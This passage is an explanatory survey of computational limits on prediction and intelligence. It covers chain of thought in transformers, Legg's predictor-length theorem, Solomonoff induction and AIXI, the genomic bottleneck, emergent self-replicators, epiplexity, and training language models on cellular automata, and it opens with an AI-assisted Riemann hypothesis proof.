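A recent example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt on the problem by an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Claude failed, though it improved a bound on the proportion of zeros that lie on the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a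 mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he and Claude had found together.

The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the reasoning. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this version also passed every check.

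*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a three-stage proof that deals with all the zeros at once. Checking them one at a time could never prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many. The first and hardest stage puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that any zero to the right of the critical line would violate this limit. The third rules out zeros to the left, because the zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line.

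For 167 years, then, a proof existed that nobody had found. An irreducible process has no shortcut, so greater intelligence can't find one, but the two situations can look the same from the outside. People's failure to find a shortcut for Rule 30 was never strong evidence that none exists, and it looks weaker now that AI has found arguments that people missed for much longer. AI might find a shortcut for Rule 30 or prove that there isn't one. It can't find a shortcut that a theorem already rules out, such as a method that would greatly speed up an efficient universal machine on every input.

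The Riemann hypothesis also fits the idea of a pocket of reducibility. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate, but the exact number still has to be calculated.

Two months before the proof, Wolfram's *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026) described AI as most useful for searching the mathematical literature and connecting results. A person may have read hundreds of papers, while an AI has in effect read millions and can easily try many combinations. Wolfram argued that human imagination remains central to mathematics because people use it to choose which questions to ask.

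The proof supports part of this. A human posed the question, and Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, then guided it to the right counterpart of that setting. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. At one point Claude proposed a chain of mathematical transformations whose length grows with the size of the problem, a step Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. By his account, Claude did much more than connect published results. The proof can't show whether an AI could also choose a question as fruitful as Riemann's.

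### Why neural networks need to work in steps

When a process has no shortcut, an AI has to carry out the steps itself or run a program that does. Many neural networks can't carry out a long series of steps in one pass. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the words at once but needs the results of the previous layer. A calculation in which every step depends on the last can therefore need more layers than the network has.

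A layer could cover several steps at once, as a large table can for Rule 30, but such tables soon become impractically big. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in neural networks, where using fewer layers can require making them exponentially wider.

One solution is to let the network write down intermediate results, a technique known as chain of thought. The network reads back each result and passes it through all the layers again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can, if it writes down T steps. The proof shows that suitable settings for the network exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

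Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks. The first, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The others were combining a series of shuffles, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out the output of a logic circuit. A few layers were enough for these three tasks when the networks wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed completely.

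Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that chain of thought adds little to a transformer's computational power when the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but substantially more when it is proportional to the length itself. For an input of 1,000 words, that is the difference between about ten steps and about a thousand.

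Some tasks need more than a fixed number of layers but can still be done largely in parallel. A team could combine 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the 500 results in pairs, and so on. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial only if no network of reasonable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows about as slowly as the number of rounds does here. Their first example is predicting Rule 110, which is P-complete and therefore inherently serial if P and NC differ. They think that simulating many moving bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial.

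Ordinary transformers can't solve such problems in general in one pass, but networks that write out their steps or run the same layers repeatedly can. Diffusion models build an image by refining random noise over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that even infinitely many rounds don't give them this ability if the network inside has a fixed number of layers.

These results are about solving every case of a problem exactly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most cases in practice, or give close enough answers. For example, a network might predict the coarse version of Rule 146 in far fewer layers than it would need for the full pattern.

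A system can also save work by tracking a process as it happens. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall in a video. A model that stores the ball's position and speed can update them with a small calculation for each frame. Without this record, it has to work forward from the last frame in which the ball was visible, through every collision since. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why video generators often produce physically impossible scenes, since their training rewards them for getting the next frame right but doesn't encourage them to track hidden objects.

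## How long must the rules for general intelligence be?

Chain of thought gives a neural network more steps to work with, but some programs are too short to succeed at prediction however many steps they take. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and asked how long a predictor's program must be to learn every sequence up to a given description length.

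### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg considered only infinite sequences that some program can write out.

A predictor might first guess 0 and then always guess that the last symbol will repeat. Writing the opposite of each guess defeats it. It guesses 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second is 0. The result is 101010..., a simple pattern, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A predictor that expects the symbols to alternate handles this sequence, but the same method defeats it with 1111....

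The trick works on every predictor:

1. Run the predictor on an empty string and write the opposite of its guess.
2. Run it on everything written so far and write the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

These instructions are a program for the sequence, consisting of the predictor and a short loop. Suppose the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the loop adds 200. The sequence then has a description length of at most 10,200 bits, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. So no 10,000-bit predictor can learn every sequence with a description length of up to 10,200 bits. In general, if the loop takes c bits, a predictor that learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must be longer than n − c bits. To learn every sequence with a description length of up to a million bits, a predictor must be nearly a million bits long.

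A predictor that randomizes its guesses does no better than a coin flip, because the loop can compute which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

Legg also showed that a predictor doesn't need to be much longer than this. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits. Some write symbols forever and the rest stop or get stuck, and no general method can tell which. Suppose h of them write forever and the predictor has the number h built in. To predict the next symbol, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have written enough symbols to reach that position, then stops waiting for the rest. It copies the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the data so far. Wrong programs eventually disagree with the data, so at some point the predictor stops making mistakes. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 10,000 this is about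 10,028 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the code.

Nobody can build this predictor without knowing h, and beyond a certain size nobody can prove that any predictor works. Suppose a system of axioms proves only true statements, including that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to 10,000 bits. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, find the first of this kind and output its predictor. The program would need only the axioms, a fixed search routine and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. If the axioms are reasonably short, the program describes the predictor in far fewer than 10,000 bits, which the theorem rules out, so the proof can't exist. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any such system leaves some truths unprovable. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms the limit is around n = 1,000. He concludes that very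 powerful predictors must be complex, and that people will have to develop them mainly by experiment.

### Which sequences need long predictors?

An intelligent system doesn't have to learn every sequence. Short predictors can also learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. Suppose a sequence repeats a random million-bit block forever. Its description length is about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it given enough data. The program stores the million bits in memory, so its code stays short.

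Legg proved that sequences that need long predictors are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, however long the sequence's description is. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the first one that fits the data. The time limit serves the same purpose as the number h did earlier. A sequence that needs a long predictor must exceed the 2ⁿ limit again and again, and by the 500th symbol that limit is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps. If no physical process can do that much computing, nobody will encounter such a sequence, and the theorem sets no minimum length for intelligence in the real world.

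The short predictor is just as impractical, because running it takes even more steps than computing the sequences it learns. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time. If a predictor has limited time for each guess, the sequence that defeats it takes only slightly longer to compute. Such a sequence could arise in practice, for example in a guessing game against an opponent who has a copy of the player's program. The constraint is therefore on length and time together, and a short program can sometimes make up for being short by running longer.

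Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs a single predictor to compete with every forecaster whose loops all have a number of repetitions fixed before the loop begins. This restriction guarantees that the forecasters finish, but still allows almost any program people would want to run and many that would take far too long. The predictor works down a numbered list of these forecasters, adding new ones at set times and giving more weight to those that have done well. On any sequence, its average error ends up no worse than that of any forecaster on the list, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. A sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts still defeats it, but no forecaster on the list can beat a coin flip on that sequence in the long run.

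### Short definitions that no computer can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal predictor in one line. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the definition as

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

where x is the data so far. This is the probability that a universal machine outputs x if coin flips supply its program. To predict the next symbol, compare M(x followed by 1) with M(x followed by 0). Suppose that only three programs fit the data, and that they are 10, 12 and 15 bits long. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. If the shortest predicts 1 and the others predict 0, the probability of a 1 is 32/41, or 78%. For data from any source with computable probabilities, these predictions rapidly approach the true ones.

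Hutter extended this to a system that acts, called AIXI, whose definition still fits on one line. At each step, AIXI considers every way it could behave from then on and every program that could be producing what it observes, again giving short programs more weight. It then takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward.

Neither definition can be run as a program. Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually output x, which is as hard as the halting problem. No method can avoid this, because if Solomonoff's predictor were computable, a program could output the opposite of each of its predictions, producing a computable sequence that the predictor could never learn. Leshem traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Solomonoff's short definition doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because the theorem concerns predictors that a computer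 can run.

Hutter describes a computable version, AIXItl, which is limited to programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per decision. He says it outperforms every other agent within those limits. Its own code can be short because it only has to generate and test other programs, but each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. For programs of up to 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes), 2ˡ has 3,011 digits. If Hutter is right, a very short rule could be generally intelligent given enough experience and an impractical amount of computing. A longer program that already contains useful knowledge and methods can avoid most of that search.

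Approximations that need less computation may lose the properties that make Solomonoff's ideal predictor attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computable approximation matches its long-run behavior. The predictor's weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor can be close to Solomonoff's on average and still do very badly in a particular environment. In the worst case, its total error roughly doubles with each bit added to the environment's description.

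### What grows in a closed system?

Results like Legg's might suggest that a mind can't improve itself without outside information. The argument is that solving harder problems takes a longer description, and a closed system can't lengthen its own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008).

Yudkowsky accepts the point about closed systems, as long as they are deterministic. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of a contest among them. The winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its description length is no greater than the program's. Even specifying an organism picked at random from the whole history would add only 147 bits, enough to give each of the 10⁴⁴ its own number.

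But the conclusion doesn't follow, because theorems of this kind show only that a short program can't solve every problem up to some size, not that a longer program can solve more. Yudkowsky notes that swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would increase a mind's description length without teaching it any mathematics. By contrast, the winner of the simulated contest could do things in an hour that its ancestors could never do, with no increase in description length.

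The rules of chess take a page or two, and they determine the best move in every position. A complete table of best moves can therefore be described very briefly, by giving the rules and an instruction to search every line of play. Nobody has enough computing power to produce the table, but a player with the table would never lose from a position that could be won or drawn. The table contains almost no information beyond the rules, but it would be extremely useful because the work of finding their consequences would already be done. Evolution inside a closed simulation could do something similar by producing organisms that act quickly on regularities hidden in the simulation's rules.

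Description length misses this kind of growth because it ignores computing time. Entropy has a similar limitation in physics. It only increases in a closed system, while the system's "interestingness" seems to rise and then fall. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson sketched an explanation of this pattern using ideas from description length. Epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, is a more recent attempt to measure what ordinary description length leaves out.

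Yudkowsky's reply works best for mathematics, where a sealed system could in principle work out everything for itself, and less well for goals in a particular world. A sealed simulation might produce people who speak thousands of languages, but nothing inside it would show which of them, if any, is French. Yudkowsky accepts that you can learn where you are in the universe by observing the real stars. Facts like this have to come from outside, but a system that can learn doesn't need them in its initial rules.

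### The genome as an upper limit

General intelligence can develop from a limited set of inherited instructions, as it does in humans. *The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome* reports that a Southern Han Chinese man's genome has 3,099,707,698 bases. Each base is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record. The whole sequence therefore takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People inherit two copies of most of this sequence, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

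Listing the brain's wiring would take far more space than the genome has. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives an estimate of 164 trillion connections for the neocortex alone, which would bring the ratio close to a million.

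The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, not a wiring diagram. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". It doesn't affect very small animals. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has ample room to list all of its 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections.

The genome can encode specific skills. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, though he accepts that humans learn more than perhaps any other animal.

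Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave each neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, acting as the genome, took the labels of two neurons as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

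Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network with about 2,000 adjustable numbers to generate a large one, with about 600,000, that recognises handwritten digits. The large network got 94% of new digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a network trained in the usual way. When they shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. With 1,038-fold compression instead of 322-fold, the generated network got 79% right. A network for classifying colour photographs reached 76% after 92-fold compression, compared with 89% when fully trained.

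These are much smaller compressions than the genome's, and the compressed rules were mostly specific to one task. The digit rules gave a network no initial advantage in learning to recognise clothes, and slowed its learning slightly, but the early layers of the photograph network helped another network learn to read house numbers. How hard a network is to compress also depends on its task. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks trained to match a new input to an earlier one were consistently harder to compress than networks trained to check whether a count was odd or even.

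A person's inherited rules take up at most 775 megabytes, and the brain's share is smaller because many genes do other work. No known argument gives a lower limit anywhere near that figure. The figure counts only the DNA, which also needs a living cell to read it, a body, and years of experience among other people. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that random events during development make each brain's exact wiring impossible to predict from the genome. Describing a particular brain therefore takes much more information, but the random details are not obviously useful.

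The genome's size also doesn't show how hard it was to find, because a short set of rules can take an enormous amount of data and work to produce. Zador compares evolution to a slow learning process that drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

### Short code and large networks

Artificial neural networks also come from short instructions. Programmers write the code that trains a network, and training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect each other. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calculates the size of stored weights by multiplying their number by the bits used for each. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights would take up two terabytes. If the training code took up one megabyte, the weights would be two million times as large.

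If training is exactly repeatable, anyone with the code, the training data and the random seed can reproduce the weights. The description length of the weights is therefore at most the total length of these three. For a network trained on text, almost all of that total is the text, so calling the network the product of a simple rule leaves out most of what went into it.

A network that learns a game only by playing against itself is a better example of a simple rule. Zador's example is an instruction to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best. Training uses no records of human games, so the code and a short seed are enough to compute all the weights, however many there are. This works because the rules of Go contain all the information needed to work out how to win, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer. We have no set of rules that short for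 persuading a customer or repairing a roof.

Rule length also affects how much data learning requires. Suppose a learner considers every rule of up to 10,000 bits and picks one that fits all its examples. Under a standard way of coding rules, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. A rule that is wrong in 1% of cases has a 0.99 chance of fitting one randomly chosen example and a 0.99ᵐ chance of fitting m. The chance that at least one such rule fits all m examples is therefore at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99ᵐ. With 691,000 examples, this bound is less than one in 100,000.

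This comes to about 69 examples per bit, so a rule twice as long needs about twice as much data for the same guarantee. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses an argument of this kind to show the advantage of choosing the shortest rule that fits. The data needed then depends on the length of the true rule, even if the learner can express much longer ones. The guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind as the examples, and it doesn't limit how long the search for the rule will take.

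### Self-replicators from random programs

Evolution can only begin once something copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for the start of self-copying in a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The programming language has ten instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy a byte, or repeat a loop. Bytes that don't stand for an instruction do nothing. The computer repeatedly joins two programs end to end, runs the result and separates them again. Programs can overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing rewards any particular behaviour.

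In 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so these programs were rarely there from the start. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a self-replicator as soon as it appears, before it spreads. This let them compare the soup with generating random programs and testing them one by one.

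| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but counting the byte 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

The soup was better at finding self-replicators than uniformly random sampling of programs, but much worse than random sampling with a better mix of bytes. The byte 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a pointer that starts 64 places ahead is already in the right place to write a copy. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-replicators, though self-replicators still need it to spread.

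The soup is a clear case of Yudkowsky's closed system. A short program generates its initial 8 megabytes of random bytes from a seed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the description length of everything in the soup therefore can't exceed the size of the program. To detect when replicators take over, they subtract the soup's compressed size per byte from the randomness of its individual bytes. The result is close to zero for noise and high for a soup full of copies.

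The rule in these experiments is tiny, the data contain nothing about the outside world, and the computing is modest. But the choice of language matters a lot. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can still carry out any computation. The shortest self-replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes, and a modified version of the language cut this to 25. No self-replicator arose by chance in either version, even after billions of executions, although a hand-written one quickly took over when they added it to the soup.

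The programs that emerged copy themselves, and some later displaced others, but nobody has shown that they solve problems or pursue goals in unfamiliar settings. Finding one by uniform random sampling takes 29 million attempts, about as many as it takes to guess 25 coin flips in a row. Each further bit that must be right doubles the number of attempts. If a generally intelligent program needed even 1,000 bits to be right by chance, random sampling would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts, so a search would have to build on earlier successes, as natural selection does.

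## What neural networks learn from simple rules

Training a neural network on a simple rule's output is another way to get something useful from the rule. The network can have millions of weights, but their description length can stay small because the data come from an eight-bit rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that description length is the wrong measure for a learner with limited computing power, and proposes epiplexity instead.

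### Structure and noise under a time limit

Epiplexity builds on the older idea of describing data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to everything a source might produce, and the second is a list of bits that identifies what the source did produce. If the program assigns the actual data a probability of p, the list takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A longer program makes the whole description shorter if it shortens the list by more than its own extra length.

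Suppose a source produces a million bits in pairs, where the first bit of each pair is a coin flip and the second repeats it. A program that treats every bit as a coin flip might be 100 bits long, and it needs a list of all million bits to reproduce the data. A program that repeats each flip might be 200 bits long, but it needs a list of only the 500,000 flips, so the total description is much shorter.

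Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that runs within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest value of

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the program gives to data x, and the average is over everything the source might produce. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, or learnable structure. The average is the time-bounded entropy, or remaining unpredictability. If no program beats the 200-bit one in the example, the source has 200 bits of structure and 500,000 bits of unpredictability.

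The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long output that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns 256-bit seeds into million-bit outputs. A program with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so the output would contain only 256 bits of unpredictability. But no program can do noticeably better in limited time than treating the output as coin flips. Finzi and colleagues proved that, under a time limit, such an output has almost the maximum unpredictability and almost no structure.

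Finzi and colleagues also proved that a deterministic program can greatly increase unpredictability, and that the order in which a learner sees two pieces of data can change how unpredictable they are together. These proofs rely on standard assumptions in cryptography, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under the same kind of assumption, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their output length, which guarantees only a very modest amount of structure. No theorem shows that a short, fast program can produce data with far more learnable structure than the program itself contains. They think this is likely, but their evidence comes from experiments.

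### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks. A network's loss is the average number of bits needed to record each token (a unit of data such as a word, part of a word or another symbol) given the network's predictions. The loss usually falls during training, and the simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

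Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 1 bit over the first 500,000 tokens and then stays there. The area is half of 500,000 × 2, or 500,000 bits. The estimate is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a very simple pattern, because it falls almost at once. The estimate is large when a network keeps improving for a long time.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, which doesn't give an upper limit on the difference, and it doesn't guarantee that the short program it measures would run within the time limit. They also use a stricter method, in which a "student" network trains on samples from a "teacher" network. The method counts the bits needed to send those samples to someone who already has the student. This gives an actual program with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as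 long. The area estimate is typically several times larger than the stricter one, though the two methods rank data sets similarly. As *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide a network's training directly.

### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues applied the idea to three elementary rules. For each rule, they used 100 million tokens of data to train networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become 48 steps later.

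| Rule | Wolfram's class | What happened to the loss | Unpredictability | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | 3 | Did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | 4 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's previous colour. Over 48 steps the colour changes cancel out, so the final row is the starting row moved 48 cells to the right. Rule 54 produces moving structures that collide in regular ways, and a network can keep improving by learning more of these patterns.

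These results describe the networks better than they describe the rules. Running any of the three rules for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, while even a small network with a million weights does about two million arithmetic operations per token. A short program that ran the rule should therefore fit easily within the time limit, and it would predict every row perfectly. By the formal definition, then, all three rules should have little structure and almost no unpredictability. The difficulty is that a network with a fixed number of layers can't easily do 48 successive steps in one pass, although Finzi and colleagues call Rule 30's output "inherently intractable to predict with limited computation". When they asked for only eight steps of Rule 30, a network learned to predict forwards as well as possible, but never in reverse.

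Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained some networks to predict Rule 54's final row directly, and others, which they call looped, to write out the rows in between. With modest computing power, the direct networks did better, and their measured structure grew as computing power increased. Above a certain level, the looped networks suddenly gave a much shorter description, and the measured structure fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped networks had probably learned the rule itself and were running it step by step.

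On this explanation, the direct networks had learned many facts about moving structures and their collisions because they didn't have enough computing power to run the rule. A person who studies gliders in the Game of Life does something similar. Finzi and colleagues define a system as emergent in this sense if the gap in epiplexity between observers with different amounts of computing power widens as the system grows. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. They also doubt that such a collapse would happen with text or images at any realistic amount of computing power. A program that simulates the physics behind a photograph might be much shorter, but no one could run it.

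### When a network must learn more than the generator does

A network may also have to do work that the program producing its data never did. Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, then had a network predict the final row with h cells of the starting row hidden. The program only had to run the rule forwards and delete those cells, while the network had to allow for 2ʰ possible starting rows.

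The loss eventually settled at about h bits per row, which is the information in the h hidden cells. But the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. We would expect this if the network learned to run every candidate for the hidden cells forwards (1,024 candidates for ten cells) and drop those that disagreed with the part of the answer it had already seen. Hiding a few cells also increased the measured structure.

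An easier version of the task avoided this exponential growth in computation. Each sequence contained 512 symbols drawn from a set of eight, and a random table set the probability of each next symbol based on the current one. The network received only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the symbols so far, although the program that produced the sequences did no estimation. The measured structure was higher than when the network received all or none of the table, because it needed both methods.

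Learning more structure may or may not help a network with a particular task. In a test with chess games, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the reverse order. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave a higher epiplexity. The networks trained that way were no better at solving chess puzzles, but much better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts everything a network learns, whether or not it is useful for the task.

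### Puzzles and chess after a single rule

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested whether training networks on elementary rules helps them with other tasks. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on a single rule. They gave each copy windows of 60 rows, 100 cells wide, and trained it to predict either the next row or the row five steps ahead. They then froze each copy's internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on the other tasks.

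In an easy puzzle, coloured squares changed colour in a fixed order. In a harder one, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The networks also predicted the next move in games between strong chess players, and the best move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Most networks eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly the networks reached 80% accuracy, and used final accuracy for chess.

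Networks trained on rules with less compressible output tended to do better. The correlation was 0.73 on the easy puzzle and 0.63 on Nim, but only 0.39 on the hard puzzle and 0.44 on chess, where complexity accounts for about 15% and 19% of the variation between networks, respectively. Class 4 rules gave the best chess results. Networks learned the easy puzzle much more slowly when trained on the same rows in shuffled order than in their original order.

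Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance peaks at intermediate complexity, the "edge of chaos". Performance correlates positively with complexity overall, so the evidence for a decline beyond the peak comes mainly from models trained on a few class 3 rules, which did badly on chess and the hard puzzle. They name Rules 105, 146 and 150, and suggest these may be too random to predict.

That explanation doesn't fit these rules. Rule 150, the XOR of all three cells, has a simple shortcut for computing later rows. Rule 105 always gives the opposite colour to Rule 150, so it has the same shortcut. Rule 146 has the same table as Rule 150 except for one entry. The three rules are closely related, so they aren't three independent examples of excessive chaos. In any case, predicting the next row takes only an eight-entry table under every elementary rule, and networks trained to predict one step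 ahead did better than those trained to predict five.

A better explanation may be that learning only part of an XOR rule doesn't improve a network's predictions. Under Rules 105 and 150, knowing the colours of any two of the three cells still leaves an even chance of guessing the new cell's colour wrong. Under most other rules, partial knowledge improves the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks trained on more complex rules paid more attention to earlier rows, although the current row is enough to determine the next one. They suggest that these networks had found needlessly complicated solutions, and that this made them more adaptable. But the attention to earlier rows could have other causes, and the experiment doesn't show that this attention produced the better scores.

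### Is exposure to complexity enough?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture from these results that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". This goes far beyond their evidence. The networks could do nothing with puzzles or chess until their input and output layers had trained on puzzles and on human games. In chess they predicted what strong players did, a much narrower task than playing to win, and nothing in their training gave them a goal. They would also still need another source for facts about the outside world.

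A weaker, more plausible version of the conjecture is that data from simple rules might teach a network general methods, such as finding an earlier pattern and continuing it, that speed up ordinary training. Researchers have tested this version on language models, where even a small reduction in training would be valuable.

### Automata before language

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained first on automata and then on ordinary text. A neural cellular automaton uses a small neural network instead of a rule table. The paper's automata ran on a 12 by 12 grid whose cells had ten possible states, and each cell's next state depended on a 3 by 3 block. A table for such a rule would need a billion entries, but a small network with random weights can replace it.

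Lee and colleagues used a new random rule for every run, and kept only runs that the compression program gzip couldn't shrink by half or more. Because the rule kept changing, a network couldn't memorise it. To predict the later grids in a run, it had to infer the rule from the earlier ones. Zhang's networks, by contrast, each trained on a single rule.

After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues replaced the input and output layers and trained the networks on web text, mathematics or computer code. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a network is about the next token. A perplexity of 14 is like choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. These are their results for networks with 1.6 billion weights:

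| Training text | Perplexity without automata | Perplexity with automata | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 13.82 | 5.7% |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 5.1% |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 4.2% |

In networks of 400 million to 3 billion weights, perplexity usually improved, by up to about 6%, and training reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Ordinary text still made up at least 96% of the tokens in every case.

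The gains on reasoning tests were small or uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a network solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a group of tasks called BigBench-Lite, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. On HumanEval, a programming test, scores were not significantly higher than those of networks that had trained only on code.

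Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, which let a network draw on earlier parts of its input. Networks trained on automata had 22 times as many "induction heads" as untrained ones. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and uses what followed it to predict the next token. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", it helps predict "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears. Ordinary text also teaches networks to do this, so training on automata may mainly have helped them learn it sooner.

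### A better starting point for the comparison

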